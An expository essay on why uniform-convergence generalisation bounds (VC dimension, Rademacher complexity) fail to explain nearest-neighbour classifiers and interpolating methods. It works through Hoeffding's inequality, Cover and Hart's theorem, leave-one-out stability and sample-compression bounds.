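# Why uniform-convergence generalisation bounds fail to explain nearest-neighbour classifiers, overparameterised regression and neural networks

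## How uniform-convergence bounds work and when they say nothing

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new examples. It began in Russia in the 1960s, and its best-known tool is the uniform-convergence bound. Such a bound guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, all predictors in a given set simultaneously have training error close to their error on fresh data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the central results in a paper whose English version appeared in 1971.

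Nearest-neighbour classifiers, linear regression with more parameters than data points, and large neural networks can all fit their training data exactly, even when the labels are replaced with random ones. Trained on the real labels, they often predict well on new data. Uniform-convergence bounds for these methods are usually vacuous, and in some cases there is no bound to compute. Explaining why requires going through the derivation in some detail, because each step introduces an assumption that matters later.

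### Training error, test error and the size of the class

In a learning problem, pairs of an input x and a label y follow an unknown probability distribution P. The learner receives n pairs drawn independently from P. A predictor f maps each input to a guessed label, and a loss function measures how bad the guess is. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error R̂(f) is the average loss of f on the n examples, and the test error R(f) is its expected loss on a fresh pair from P. The learner cannot compute R(f) without knowing P, so R̂(f) serves as an estimate. The generalisation gap, R(f) − R̂(f), measures how far off that estimate is.

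A learning method chooses its predictor from some set F, the hypothesis class: all straight lines in the plane, say, or all settings of the weights in a given network. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a predictor in F with the lowest training error. Write f̂ for the predictor that comes out, g for the member of F with the lowest test error, and B for the Bayes error, the lowest test error that any predictor whatever could reach on P. The Bayes error need not be zero. If the task is to guess a person's sex from their height, the two groups overlap and every rule makes mistakes. The shortfall of f̂ then splits in two:

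R(f̂) − B = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − B]

The left bracket is the estimation error, the extra risk from using finite data to choose a predictor from F. The right bracket is the approximation error, the gap in risk between the best predictor in F and the best possible predictor.

Enlarging F can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error, because a bigger class contains more predictors that match the sample by luck. On the classical picture, test error plotted against class size is therefore U-shaped, with underfitting on the left, overfitting on the right and the lowest error at some moderate size. The classical advice is to stop enlarging the class when the estimation error starts to grow faster than the approximation error falls. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes the formal version, structural risk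 minimisation, which arranges the class in nested subsets, trains a predictor in each, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its subset. Regularisation does much the same in a softer way, by adding a penalty on complicated functions to the training error.

This is good advice when the estimation error follows its upper bound, but the bound can rise while the error falls. Researchers later found cases in which test error falls a second time once the class has grown past interpolation, the point at which it can fit the training data exactly, including any noise. This pattern is called double descent.

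### One predictor fixed in advance

Take a single predictor f that somebody wrote down before collecting any data. Its losses on the n examples are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f), and R̂(f) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014. The inequality assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from P, and the bound does not depend on the complexity of f. It is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a constant rule, provided that the network's weights were fixed before the sample was drawn.

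This is why a held-out test set works. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, points out that a hold-out estimate is about as tight as a bound could be, but doesn't explain how a method with access only to the training data came to do well on unseen data. An explanation should use no more information than the learner had, so on this view it has to start from the training error.

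Hoeffding's inequality does not generally hold when f̂ replaces f. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with label −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The method returns the memorised label on each training input and +1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0 for every n, but its test error is one half, the same as random guessing. If Hoeffding's inequality applied to f̂, a gap this large between training and test error would have probability below 2e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ at n = 10,000.

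Nagarajan locates the error by considering, for each fixed predictor f, the set of bad samples, those on which R̂(f) and R(f) are far apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these sets is improbable, but different predictors have different bad sets. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a method that, on every sample, chooses a predictor for which that sample is bad, as the memoriser does.

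Uniform convergence repairs the argument by moving the words "for every f" inside the probability:

P( for every f in F, |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Now one bad set of samples, of probability at most δ, serves for the whole class. Outside it the two errors are close for f̂ too, however the method arrived at f̂. For empirical risk minimisation the estimation error comes under control as well:

R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)] ≤ 2ε

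The middle bracket cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest training error in F. Each outer bracket is at most ε.

### From a finite class to an infinite one

It remains to show that the uniform statement ever holds. Suppose F contains M predictors. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the M predictors has a gap of ε or more is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before gives a largest gap of

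√( (ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For a million predictors, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.030, only about twice the figure for a single predictor. The bound depends on the class size M only through ln M, so it stays small for quite large classes, until ln M approaches n. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets this as a form of Occam's razor, in that a predictor describable in far fewer than n bits is unlikely to have matched n arbitrary labels by accident.

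Zero training error makes the bound tighter. A fixed predictor with test error above ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). By a union bound over the M predictors in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, any predictor with zero training error has test error of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.0017 in the same example. The bound weakens as M grows, because a larger class gives the method more chances to find a predictor that fits the training data by luck.

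For an infinite class, even one as plain as the straight lines in the plane, M is infinite and the union bound gives nothing. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with an imaginary second sample of n examples, the ghost sample. If the training error of some predictor lies far from its test error, then it probably also lies far from the error R̂′ of the same predictor on the ghost sample. In exact form, whenever nε² ≥ 2,

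P( max over F of |R − R̂| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( max over F of |R̂ − R̂′| > ε/2 )

(strictly a supremum, but nothing here depends on the difference). The right-hand side involves only 2n points. On those points two predictors that assign the same labels are interchangeable, so the infinite class shrinks to the list of labellings it can produce. The growth function G(n), which some authors call the shattering coefficient, is the largest number of different labellings that F can produce on any n points. A union bound over labellings now gives

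P( max over F of |R − R̂| > ε ) ≤ 2 G(2n) exp(−nε²/4)

and the outcome depends on whether G(2n) or the exponential term wins. If G grows like a polynomial, the exponential term wins and the probability goes to zero. If F can label every sample in every way, then G(2n) = 2²ⁿ, and the right-hand side grows with n for every ε between 0 and 1.

A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class need not shatter every set of that size. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but they shatter no set of four. Linear classifiers in k dimensions, which split the space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension k + 1.

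VC dimension is not the same as the number of parameters. Burges reports a counterexample due to E. Levin and J. S. Denker, in which a rule that answers with the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension. If the points are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, one can produce any labelling by choosing a suitable value of a.

The link between VC dimension and growth is Sauer's lemma, which several people proved independently around 1971 and 1972. If F has finite VC dimension d, then

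G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ

where C(n,i) counts the ways to pick i points out of n, and the last step requires n ≥ d. Growth is thus either exponential for ever or polynomial beyond d, with nothing in between. The effect is drastic. There are more than 10⁶⁰²⁰ ways to label 20,000 points. Linear rules on 10 inputs, with d = 11, can produce fewer than 10⁴¹ of them.

### The bound in numbers

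Textbook versions of the VC bound differ in their constants. In the form that Burges gives, after Vapnik, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in F:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ( d (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / n )

For a linear rule on 10 inputs with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term with d is 11 × 8.51, or about 93.6, and ln(4/δ) adds 4.4. Dividing the sum by 10,000 gives 0.0098, whose square root is 0.099. A linear rule that errs on 5% of its training data therefore errs on at most 15% of new data, whatever the distribution. The bound of 0.099 is looser than the 0.014 for a predictor fixed in advance, but it is still a useful guarantee, and it tightens with more data, falling to 0.05 at about 46,000 examples.

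With the sample size held at 10,000, a larger VC dimension has the following effect.

| VC dimension d | d/n | Amount the bound adds to training error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 3,700 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.30 |

The added term exceeds one half, the error rate of a coin toss, once the VC dimension d passes about 540. It exceeds 1 once d passes roughly 3,700, and the bound is then vacuous because an error rate can't be higher than 1. When d reaches n, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.3 on the error rate.

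One might blame the constants, or the logarithm. The logarithm can indeed go. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, review the sharp result for binary classes, in which the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is, in the worst case, of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

and no argument can improve on this order. Their own theorem extends it to real-valued functions. There the fat-shattering dimension replaces d; it counts the points on which the functions can pass above or below set thresholds in every combination, with a fixed amount of room to spare. So n has to exceed d by a wide margin, however clever the proof, as long as d is all that one knows about the class and P may be anything. There is also a plain reason for this. A class with d = n shatters some set of n points. On a sample made up of those points it reaches zero training error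 whatever the labels are, and a training error of zero then carries no information.

### Rademacher complexity, and bounds in one direction only

The VC dimension depends on the class alone and ignores the distribution. Rademacher complexity takes the distribution into account. Toss a fair coin for each training input xᵢ to get a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the predictor in F whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the tosses. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over tosses and samples:

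Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

It is 0 for a class with one member, and 1 for a class that can match any sequence of tosses on the inputs that P produces. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

As von Luxburg and Schölkopf note, Rademacher bounds tend to be much sharper than VC bounds because they ignore point sets that never occur in the data. But they still take a maximum over F, so if the class can fit coin-toss labels on typical samples, Rad(F) is 1 and the bound is vacuous again.

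The usual response is to apply the bound to a smaller class of rules. Linear rules in very many dimensions have a very large VC dimension, but it shrinks if the class includes only rules with a large margin, meaning that every training point lies at least a distance ρ from the boundary. For data inside a ball of radius r, the VC dimension of such rules is at most about 4r²/ρ² + 1, regardless of the number of dimensions. Limiting the size of the weights works in a similar way. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, Nagarajan gives the resulting bound as roughly the training error plus √(‖w‖²/n), which does not include the number of parameters. Much of the later work on neural networks is a search for a bound of this kind that fits them.

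Some of these inequalities are two-sided, meaning that they bound the absolute difference |R(f) − R̂(f)|, and others are one-sided, bounding only how far test error exceeds training error. The growth-function inequality above is two-sided, while the formula from Burges and the Rademacher bound as stated here are one-sided. A one-sided bound is enough to control overfitting. It is also enough to bound the estimation error, because g does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the gap between its training and test error.

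The largest two-sided gap can be 1 even when the largest one-sided gap is 0. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution and a fixed rule determines every label. Let F contain, for each finite set T of inputs, the predictor that is wrong on T and right everywhere else. Every predictor in F has test error 0, because a new input almost never falls in a finite set. But for any sample, the predictor whose T is the set of training inputs has training error 1. The largest two-sided gap is therefore 1 for every n, although no predictor in F has a test error above its training error. The class is artificial, but it shows that an argument against two-sided bounds does not automatically apply to one-sided bounds.

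### Learnability under every distribution

A binary class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable here means that there is an algorithm, and for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ a sample size, such that for any distribution P, the algorithm's output has test error within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the agnostic version of Leslie Valiant's notion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the equivalence for the case in which some member of the class generates the labels, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) credits them with first connecting Valiant's notion to the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Zhao notes that the equivalence also holds when the labels are noisy. For binary classes, uniform convergence over all distributions also holds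 exactly when the class is learnable.

The derivation above proves one half of the theorem, that a finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence and so empirical risk minimisation learns. For the other half, suppose that F shatters sets of every size, and fix any algorithm and any sample size n. Take 2n points that F shatters, let P be uniform over them, and label each one by a fair coin toss. Whatever the tosses, F contains a predictor that labels every point correctly. The algorithm receives the labels of at most n points, and these carry no information about the other labels. Its predictions on the remaining points, which make up at least half of the total, are therefore wrong half the time on average. This makes its average test error at least one quarter, so its expected error must be at least one quarter for some particular labelling. A larger n does not help, because F also shatters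 larger sets.

For a class of infinite VC dimension, the theorem establishes that each algorithm, at each sample size n, does badly on some distribution. That distribution may change with n, and in the one used in the proof, a point's label has no connection with the labels of its neighbours. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how well a particular algorithm does on a particular distribution in which similar inputs tend to share a label. Burges used the nearest-neighbour rule in 1998 to illustrate that "infinite 'capacity' does not guarantee poor performance". The rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input, has infinite VC dimension and zero training error but can still perform well.

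The theory considers two worst cases, one over distributions and one over the predictors in the class. Using Rademacher complexity removes only the first. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf record the standard complaint about the second, that natural classifiers do not tend to pick the worst function available. A guarantee that avoided both would have to use some fact about the data or the algorithm, such as the algorithm's stability (how little its output changes when one training example changes).

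### Vacuous, inapplicable, or moving the wrong way

The complaint that uniform convergence "fails" for some predictor can mean different things, and the remedies differ too.

A vacuous bound is true but uninformative. The linear-rule formula at d = n gives one example. VC bounds for neural networks are usually vacuous too, because the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and networks often have far more parameters than training examples. A vacuous bound is not evidence against the predictor, whose test error might be 2% or 50%. The bound may become informative with more data, or with a smaller class that still contains every predictor the algorithm would produce in practice.

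In other cases the bound does not apply because a condition of its derivation fails. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no value of d to put into the formula, and Burges remarks that the bound is then "not even valid". More data does not help, and by the equivalence theorem neither does a better proof, unless it uses something about the distribution or the algorithm. The derivation also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent draws and losses within a fixed range. Squared error in regression has no fixed range without further assumptions, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a field where draws are not independent, because chemists choose which compounds to test.

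A bound can also move in the opposite direction to the real generalisation gap. Nagarajan argues that numerical size is a harsh test, because small multiplicative constants are enough to make a bound vacuous. He proposes asking instead whether the bound tracks the gap as the amount of data, the number of parameters or the label noise increases. This seems the fairer standard for an explanation, because a bound of 40 that halved whenever the gap halved would still help identify what controls the gap, while a bound below 1 that rose as the gap fell would suggest the wrong cause.

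If doubling the number of training examples quadruples the squared norm of the weight vector, the rough norm bound √(‖w‖²/n) rises by a factor of about 1.4, even though the extra data has made the real gap smaller. Nagarajan found that many norm-based measures for deep networks fail to reflect the benefit of extra data, and he regards this as a more fundamental flaw than failing to reflect small variations due to other training settings. The VC bound has a similar problem with model size, because it rises as a network gains parameters while the measured gap often stays level or shrinks.

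## The nearest-neighbour classifier

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed nearest-neighbour classification in 1951, and it is perhaps the simplest method that fits any training data exactly. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule stores the n training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest stored input. The k-nearest-neighbour rule uses the most common label among the k closest. Both rules need a measure of distance, usually straight-line distance, and a way to break ties, such as a random draw. Neither requires training beyond storing the examples. For k = 1, the stored inputs divide the space into cells, each containing the points closer to one stored input than to any other, and the predictor is constant on each cell.

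### Infinite VC dimension and zero training error

A uniform-convergence bound requires a hypothesis class, and the natural one here contains every predictor that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule could produce from a finite set of labelled points. If we store any m distinct points with any labels, the resulting predictor reproduces those labels because each point is its own nearest neighbour. The class therefore shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite. The same holds for the k-nearest-neighbour rule with any fixed k, because we can store k points with the desired label very close to each of the m points.

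Even if the class contains only predictors with n stored points, the only kind that a sample of size n can produce, it still shatters any n distinct points. The VC bound therefore remains vacuous, and so does the Rademacher bound if the inputs have a continuous distribution.

Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, note that when the inputs have a density, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error with probability one, whatever its true error.

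### Cover and Hart's theorem

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out what the test error of the rule tends to as the sample grows. With labels 0 and 1, let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The best possible predictor chooses the likelier label at each x, and is wrong there with probability r(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of r(x) over inputs is the Bayes error B. Cover and Hart showed that the expected test error of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to

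E[ 2η(X)(1 − η(X)) ] ≤ 2B(1 − B)

so that in the limit the rule errs at most twice as often as the best predictor.

To prove the inequality, let x be a new input and x′ its nearest stored input. As n grows, x′ approaches x, and if η is continuous then η(x′) approaches η(x). In the limit, the labels of x and x′ behave like two independent tosses of the same biased coin. The rule errs when the tosses differ, which has probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). This equals 2r(x)(1 − r(x)), because r(x) is either η(x) or 1 − η(x). Averaging over inputs gives 2E[r] − 2E[r²]. Since E[r] = B, and E[r²] is at least B² because the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, the limiting error is at most 2B(1 − B). The two sides are equal when r(x) is the same everywhere.

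This argument uses only that the nearest stored input is close and that η changes little over short distances. It does not compare test error with training error or involve a hypothesis class. Cover and Hart guaranteed the second condition by assuming that the inputs have a density and that both the density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, removed these assumptions with a short proof for all distributions in Euclidean space, and credited Charles Stone with an earlier, implicit proof. Devroye's proof relies on the standard result from analysis that, for almost every x, the values of η in a small enough ball around x are on average close to η(x), even if η is discontinuous.

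The factor-of-two guarantee depends on the choice of distance. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Pestov, 2026) shows that, in a complete separable metric space, the guarantee holds for every distribution exactly when the space satisfies a particular condition from dimension theory. Even the real line has a metric, uniformly equivalent to the usual one, under which the guarantee fails.

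### A generalisation gap that does not close

Suppose every input has a fixed correct label, but random errors flip each recorded label with probability 0.1 in both the training and test data. Then r(x) = 0.1 everywhere and the Bayes error is 10%. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule has a training error of 0 and a limiting test error of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, because it errs when exactly one of the two labels, the test point's or its nearest neighbour's, is flipped. Devroye also proved that, if no single input has positive probability, the test error for the sample drawn converges in probability to the same limit. So for large n, nearly every sample produces a predictor with a generalisation gap close to 0.18.

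The gap between training and test error stays at 0.18, so no correct bound on it can go to zero. This is a worse problem for uniform convergence than a vacuous bound, which a better proof might tighten. Shrinking the hypothesis class cannot help as long as the class still contains the predictors that the rule produces. One-sided bounds have the same problem as two-sided ones, because the test error exceeds the training error. Yet the rule is still useful, with an error rate of 18% where 10% is unavoidable. Without label noise, the limiting test error is 0 and the gap closes, even though the class is the same and still has infinite VC dimension.

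Larger values of k narrow the gap. In the table, k stays fixed while n goes to infinity, the label noise is 10%, and each training input counts as one of its own k neighbours when the training error is computed.

| k | Limiting training error | Limiting test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18.0% | 18.0 points |
| 3 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 0.9 points |

With three neighbours, two correct labels usually outvote a flipped training label, so the rule no longer fits the noise and its training error rises towards the noise level. Devroye and Wagner proved more generally that the training error of the k-nearest-neighbour rule is a reasonable estimate of its test error when k is large.

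For the test error to reach the Bayes error, k has to grow with n, but slowly enough that k/n goes to zero. As k grows, the majority label among the neighbours becomes a reliable guide to the more likely label, by the law of large numbers, and the shrinking k/n keeps those neighbours close to the new input. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions. Stone proved in 1977 that the test error then tends to the Bayes error for every distribution in Euclidean space, a property called universal consistency. According to Pestov, this was the first such proof for any learning rule.

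Universal consistency is compatible with the theorem that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable, because the sample size needed in Stone's result can depend on the distribution.

This matters in practice when the inputs have many dimensions. If they are spread evenly over a cube with D dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks like n^(−1/D). Halving that distance takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions, about 1,000 times as much in ten and about a million times as much in twenty. Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss (2017), in *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression*, say that the worst-case rates for nearest-neighbour methods depend exponentially on the dimension. The Cover–Hart limit is the same in every dimension, but when there are many dimensions and the data has no simpler structure, a real sample may be far too small to reach it.

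### Estimating the error by leaving one example out

The Cover–Hart limit depends on the unknown Bayes error, so a user cannot calculate from it how well the rule does on a particular problem. The training error does not help, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. The leave-one-out estimate, called the deleted estimate in older literature, avoids this problem. It is the share of training examples that the rule misclassifies when it predicts each label from the other n − 1 examples. In the 10% noise example, a removed input and its nearest remaining neighbour have different labels about 18% of the time, which matches the rule's test error. In general, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the expected test error of the same rule with n − 1 training examples.

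Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, bounded how far the estimate strays. Their result covers every k-local rule, meaning any rule whose prediction depends only on the new input and its k nearest training examples. Write L for the leave-one-out estimate and R for the test error of the predictor trained on all n examples. In the form that Devroye and Wagner quote, the bound is

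E[(L − R)²] ≤ (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n²

For k = 1 and n = 10,000, the right-hand side is about 0.000625, and its square root is 0.025. By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate is within 0.112 of the test error with probability at least 95%. This is close to the 0.099 that the VC formula gives for a linear rule on 10 inputs at the same sample size. The 0.112 bound holds for every distribution and every input dimension, even though the nearest-neighbour rule's class has infinite VC dimension.

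In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi derive the guarantee from the small chance that deleting one training example changes a prediction. For any method whose output does not depend on the order of the training examples, let q be the probability that deleting one example changes the prediction at a fresh input. Then the mean-square difference between L and R is at most 1/n + 6q. For a k-local rule, the deletion can change the prediction only if the deleted example was among the k nearest neighbours of the fresh input. All n examples are equally likely to be among them, so q is at most k/n and the bound becomes (6k + 1)/n, nearly the same as Rogers and Wagner's.

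So the proof relies on a property of the algorithm instead of the size of the class. A typical prediction seldom depends on any particular training example. This form of algorithmic stability holds only on average over fresh inputs. Deleting an example may well flip the prediction at that example's input, so the rule lacks uniform stability, a stronger property that limits the change at every input.

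An example in the same book shows that, without locality, the leave-one-out estimate can be far from the true error. Let the labels be coin tosses independent of the inputs, let n be even, and set k = n − 1. The true error is one half. But if the sample contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, removing any example leaves a majority of the opposite label, so the leave-one-out estimate is 1. For n = 10,000 this happens in about 0.8% of samples. The bound does not rule this out, because 6k/n is then nearly 6.

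Devroye and Wagner also derived bounds in which the probability of a large discrepancy falls exponentially with n. These bounds depend on the dimension D through the largest number of points that can share a nearest neighbour, which is at most 3^D − 1. They are useful only for very large samples. At n = 10,000 and k = 1, the exponential bound on the chance of a discrepancy above 0.1 is vacuous even in one dimension, whereas Chebyshev's inequality bounds that chance at about 6%.

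The leave-one-out estimate, like a held-out test set, measures the test error but does not explain why it is low. The explanation has to come from the conditions in Cover and Hart's proof, which are that nearby inputs tend to have similar label probabilities and that the sample is dense enough to contain nearby inputs.

### Rules that fit the noise and still approach the Bayes error

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule fits noisy labels and has excess error, while the k-nearest-neighbour rule with growing k reaches the Bayes error by no longer fitting them. However, fitting noise does not always lead to excess error. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) quote a standard textbook on nonparametric statistics that dismissed one procedure because its output might be a function that "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". They then give two local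 methods that contradict this remark.

The first is simplicial interpolation. It divides the region spanned by the training inputs into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and figures with D + 1 corners in D dimensions), with a training input at every corner. Inside each simplex it interpolates linearly between the labels at the corners, and it predicts 1 where the result exceeds one half. Suppose the correct label throughout a simplex is 0 but noise has changed the label at one corner to 1. The interpolated value exceeds one half only in a half-scale copy of the simplex at that corner, so the method gets 1/2^D of the volume wrong. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule gets about 1/D of it wrong. In ten dimensions, that is roughly 0.1% for simplicial interpolation and 10% for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule.

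In any fixed dimension D, the error of simplicial interpolation generally stays above the Bayes error, but the gap shrinks as D grows. For inputs spread uniformly over a polytope, the limiting excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√D. It falls exponentially in D if η also stays a fixed distance away from one half and varies smoothly except at the boundary between the classes. These improvements apply only in the limit of infinite data, and the number of examples needed to get near that limit grows very rapidly with D.

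The second method reaches the Bayes error in every dimension D. It takes a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest neighbours, in which a neighbour's weight goes to infinity as its distance goes to zero. One such weight is t^(−a), where t is the distance to the neighbour divided by the distance to the (k + 1)th nearest, and a lies between 0 and D/2. At a training input, the infinite weight makes the average equal the recorded label, so the method fits the data exactly. A little further away, the weights become more equal and the prediction is close to that of an ordinary k-nearest-neighbour rule.

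Donald Shepard used singular weights of this kind to interpolate data in 1968, without statistical guarantees. In 1998 Devroye, Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved consistency, but gave no rate of convergence, for the Hilbert kernel, which averages over all n training examples with weight equal to distance to the power −D. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, showed that a singular kernel with a limited radius attains the best possible worst-case rate for regression, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra sharpened their own analysis to obtain the same rate. If η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′, the mean squared error in estimating η falls like n^(−2/(2+D)). Interpolation therefore does not worsen the rate, although in ten dimensions reducing the error tenfold still takes a million times as much data.

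A rough calculation shows how the method can get every flipped training example wrong and still be right almost everywhere. Near a flipped example, the wrong label wins only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other neighbours, which is of order k. This happens only when t is below about k^(−1/a), in a patch with about k^(−D/a) times the probability of the whole neighbourhood. A neighbourhood of k examples holds a share k/n of the probability, and 10% noise produces about 0.1n flipped examples, so their patches have a total probability of about 0.1k^(1−D/a). This goes to zero as k grows. With D = 10, a = 2.5 and k = 100, the total is about one in ten million. Under the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, the cells of the flipped examples cover about 10% of the probability. The rule is wrong 90% of the time inside those cells and 10% of the time elsewhere, so its error rate is about 0.09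 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Together the patches become tiny, but they still occur throughout the input space. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that if every input has some label noise, then for large n every point of the input space is, with high probability, arbitrarily close to a point where an interpolating rule disagrees with the best predictor. This happens because flipped examples turn up in every region, and the rule is wrong at each of them. The Hilbert kernel's estimate at any fixed input almost surely never converges as n grows, so mistakes at that input recur forever, even though the error averaged over inputs tends to the Bayes error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra suggest that similar geometry may explain adversarial examples, though this remains a conjecture for neural networks. An adversarial example is an input altered by a tiny, deliberately chosen change that causes a mistake. A random perturbation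 will hardly ever land in a patch, but a directed search can find one.

These rules are harder to explain with a bound based on training error. When training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error, which tends to the Bayes error for a consistent rule. In the 10% example, a tight bound on the gap would have to converge to 0.10, which depends on the noise and not on the function class. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra instead analyse the test error directly, as Cover and Hart did, and leave open whether any capacity bound could explain it. Their explanation relies on each training example affecting only nearby predictions. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov say it is unclear whether overparameterised neural networks behave in a similar way. Least-squares regression can also fit noise with little increase in test error, though by a different mechanism.

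### Uniform bounds for smaller sets of stored points

A defender of uniform convergence can reply that the trouble comes from storing everything. If the rule keeps only m points, with m fixed in advance, the class has finite capacity again. Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds with the Resubstitution Error Estimate*, had already given bounds on the difference between training and test error for nearest-neighbour rules with a reduced sample size. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi set a version as an exercise. If the m stored points depend on the data in any way whatever, the probability that the two errors differ by ε or more is at most

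8 n^(Dm(m−1)) exp(−nε²/32)

The power of n counts labellings. Each pair of stored points contributes a flat boundary halfway between them, and a flat boundary can split n points in only polynomially many ways. The exponential term therefore outweighs the power of n once n is large enough, but the n required can be very large. With ten stored points in ten dimensions, the exponent of n is 900, and reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 50 million examples.

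Sample compression does much better by requiring that the stored points come from the training set. Suppose that m of the n training examples are enough to reconstruct the predictor. There are at most n^m ways to choose them in order. Once the choice is fixed, so is the predictor, and the other n − m examples serve as a test set for it. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the choices show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the error on those other examples by at most

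√( (m ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − m)) )

The bound no longer depends on the dimension. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and m = 20, it is 0.097. At m = 2,000 it is vacuous, and at m = n, which is the original 1-nearest-neighbour rule, the formula divides by zero because no examples remain to test on.

Kontorovich and colleagues analysed an algorithm built on a sharper bound of this type. For each distance γ that occurs between two training inputs, the algorithm selects a subset of the inputs such that no two are within γ of each other and every training input is within γ of a selected one. It gives each selected input the majority label among the training examples in its cell, then keeps the value of γ with the lowest bound on test error. Each stored point uses two training examples, one for its position and one for its label, so the m = 20 above corresponds to ten stored points. They proved that the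 algorithm's test error tends to the Bayes error whenever the input space has finite doubling dimension, a measure of how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. The test error also tends to the Bayes error in one infinite-dimensional example where the k-nearest-neighbour rule fails. Earlier work had achieved consistency by regularising the 1-nearest-neighbour rule with a margin, a minimum distance between training points of opposite classes, chosen by structural risk minimisation.

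Unlike Cover and Hart's theorem and the convergence rates, these methods provide a bound that a user can compute from the sample, but the compressed rule no longer fits the training data exactly. In the 10% noise example, majority labels override the flipped ones, so the compressed rule's training error rises to about 10% as its test error falls towards 10%, and the gap closes. The bound applies to the compressed rule and not to the rule that stores every example, which still has a training error of 0 and a test error of 18%.

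## A convex problem that can be learned without uniform convergence

The nearest-neighbour rule can do well without uniform convergence, but the sample size it needs depends on the distribution. In binary classification, any class that can be learned with one sample size for all distributions also has uniform convergence. Other kinds of problem can be learnable in this sense without uniform convergence. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which uniform convergence fails at every sample size and minimising the training error gives a bad answer, yet simple algorithms learn at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

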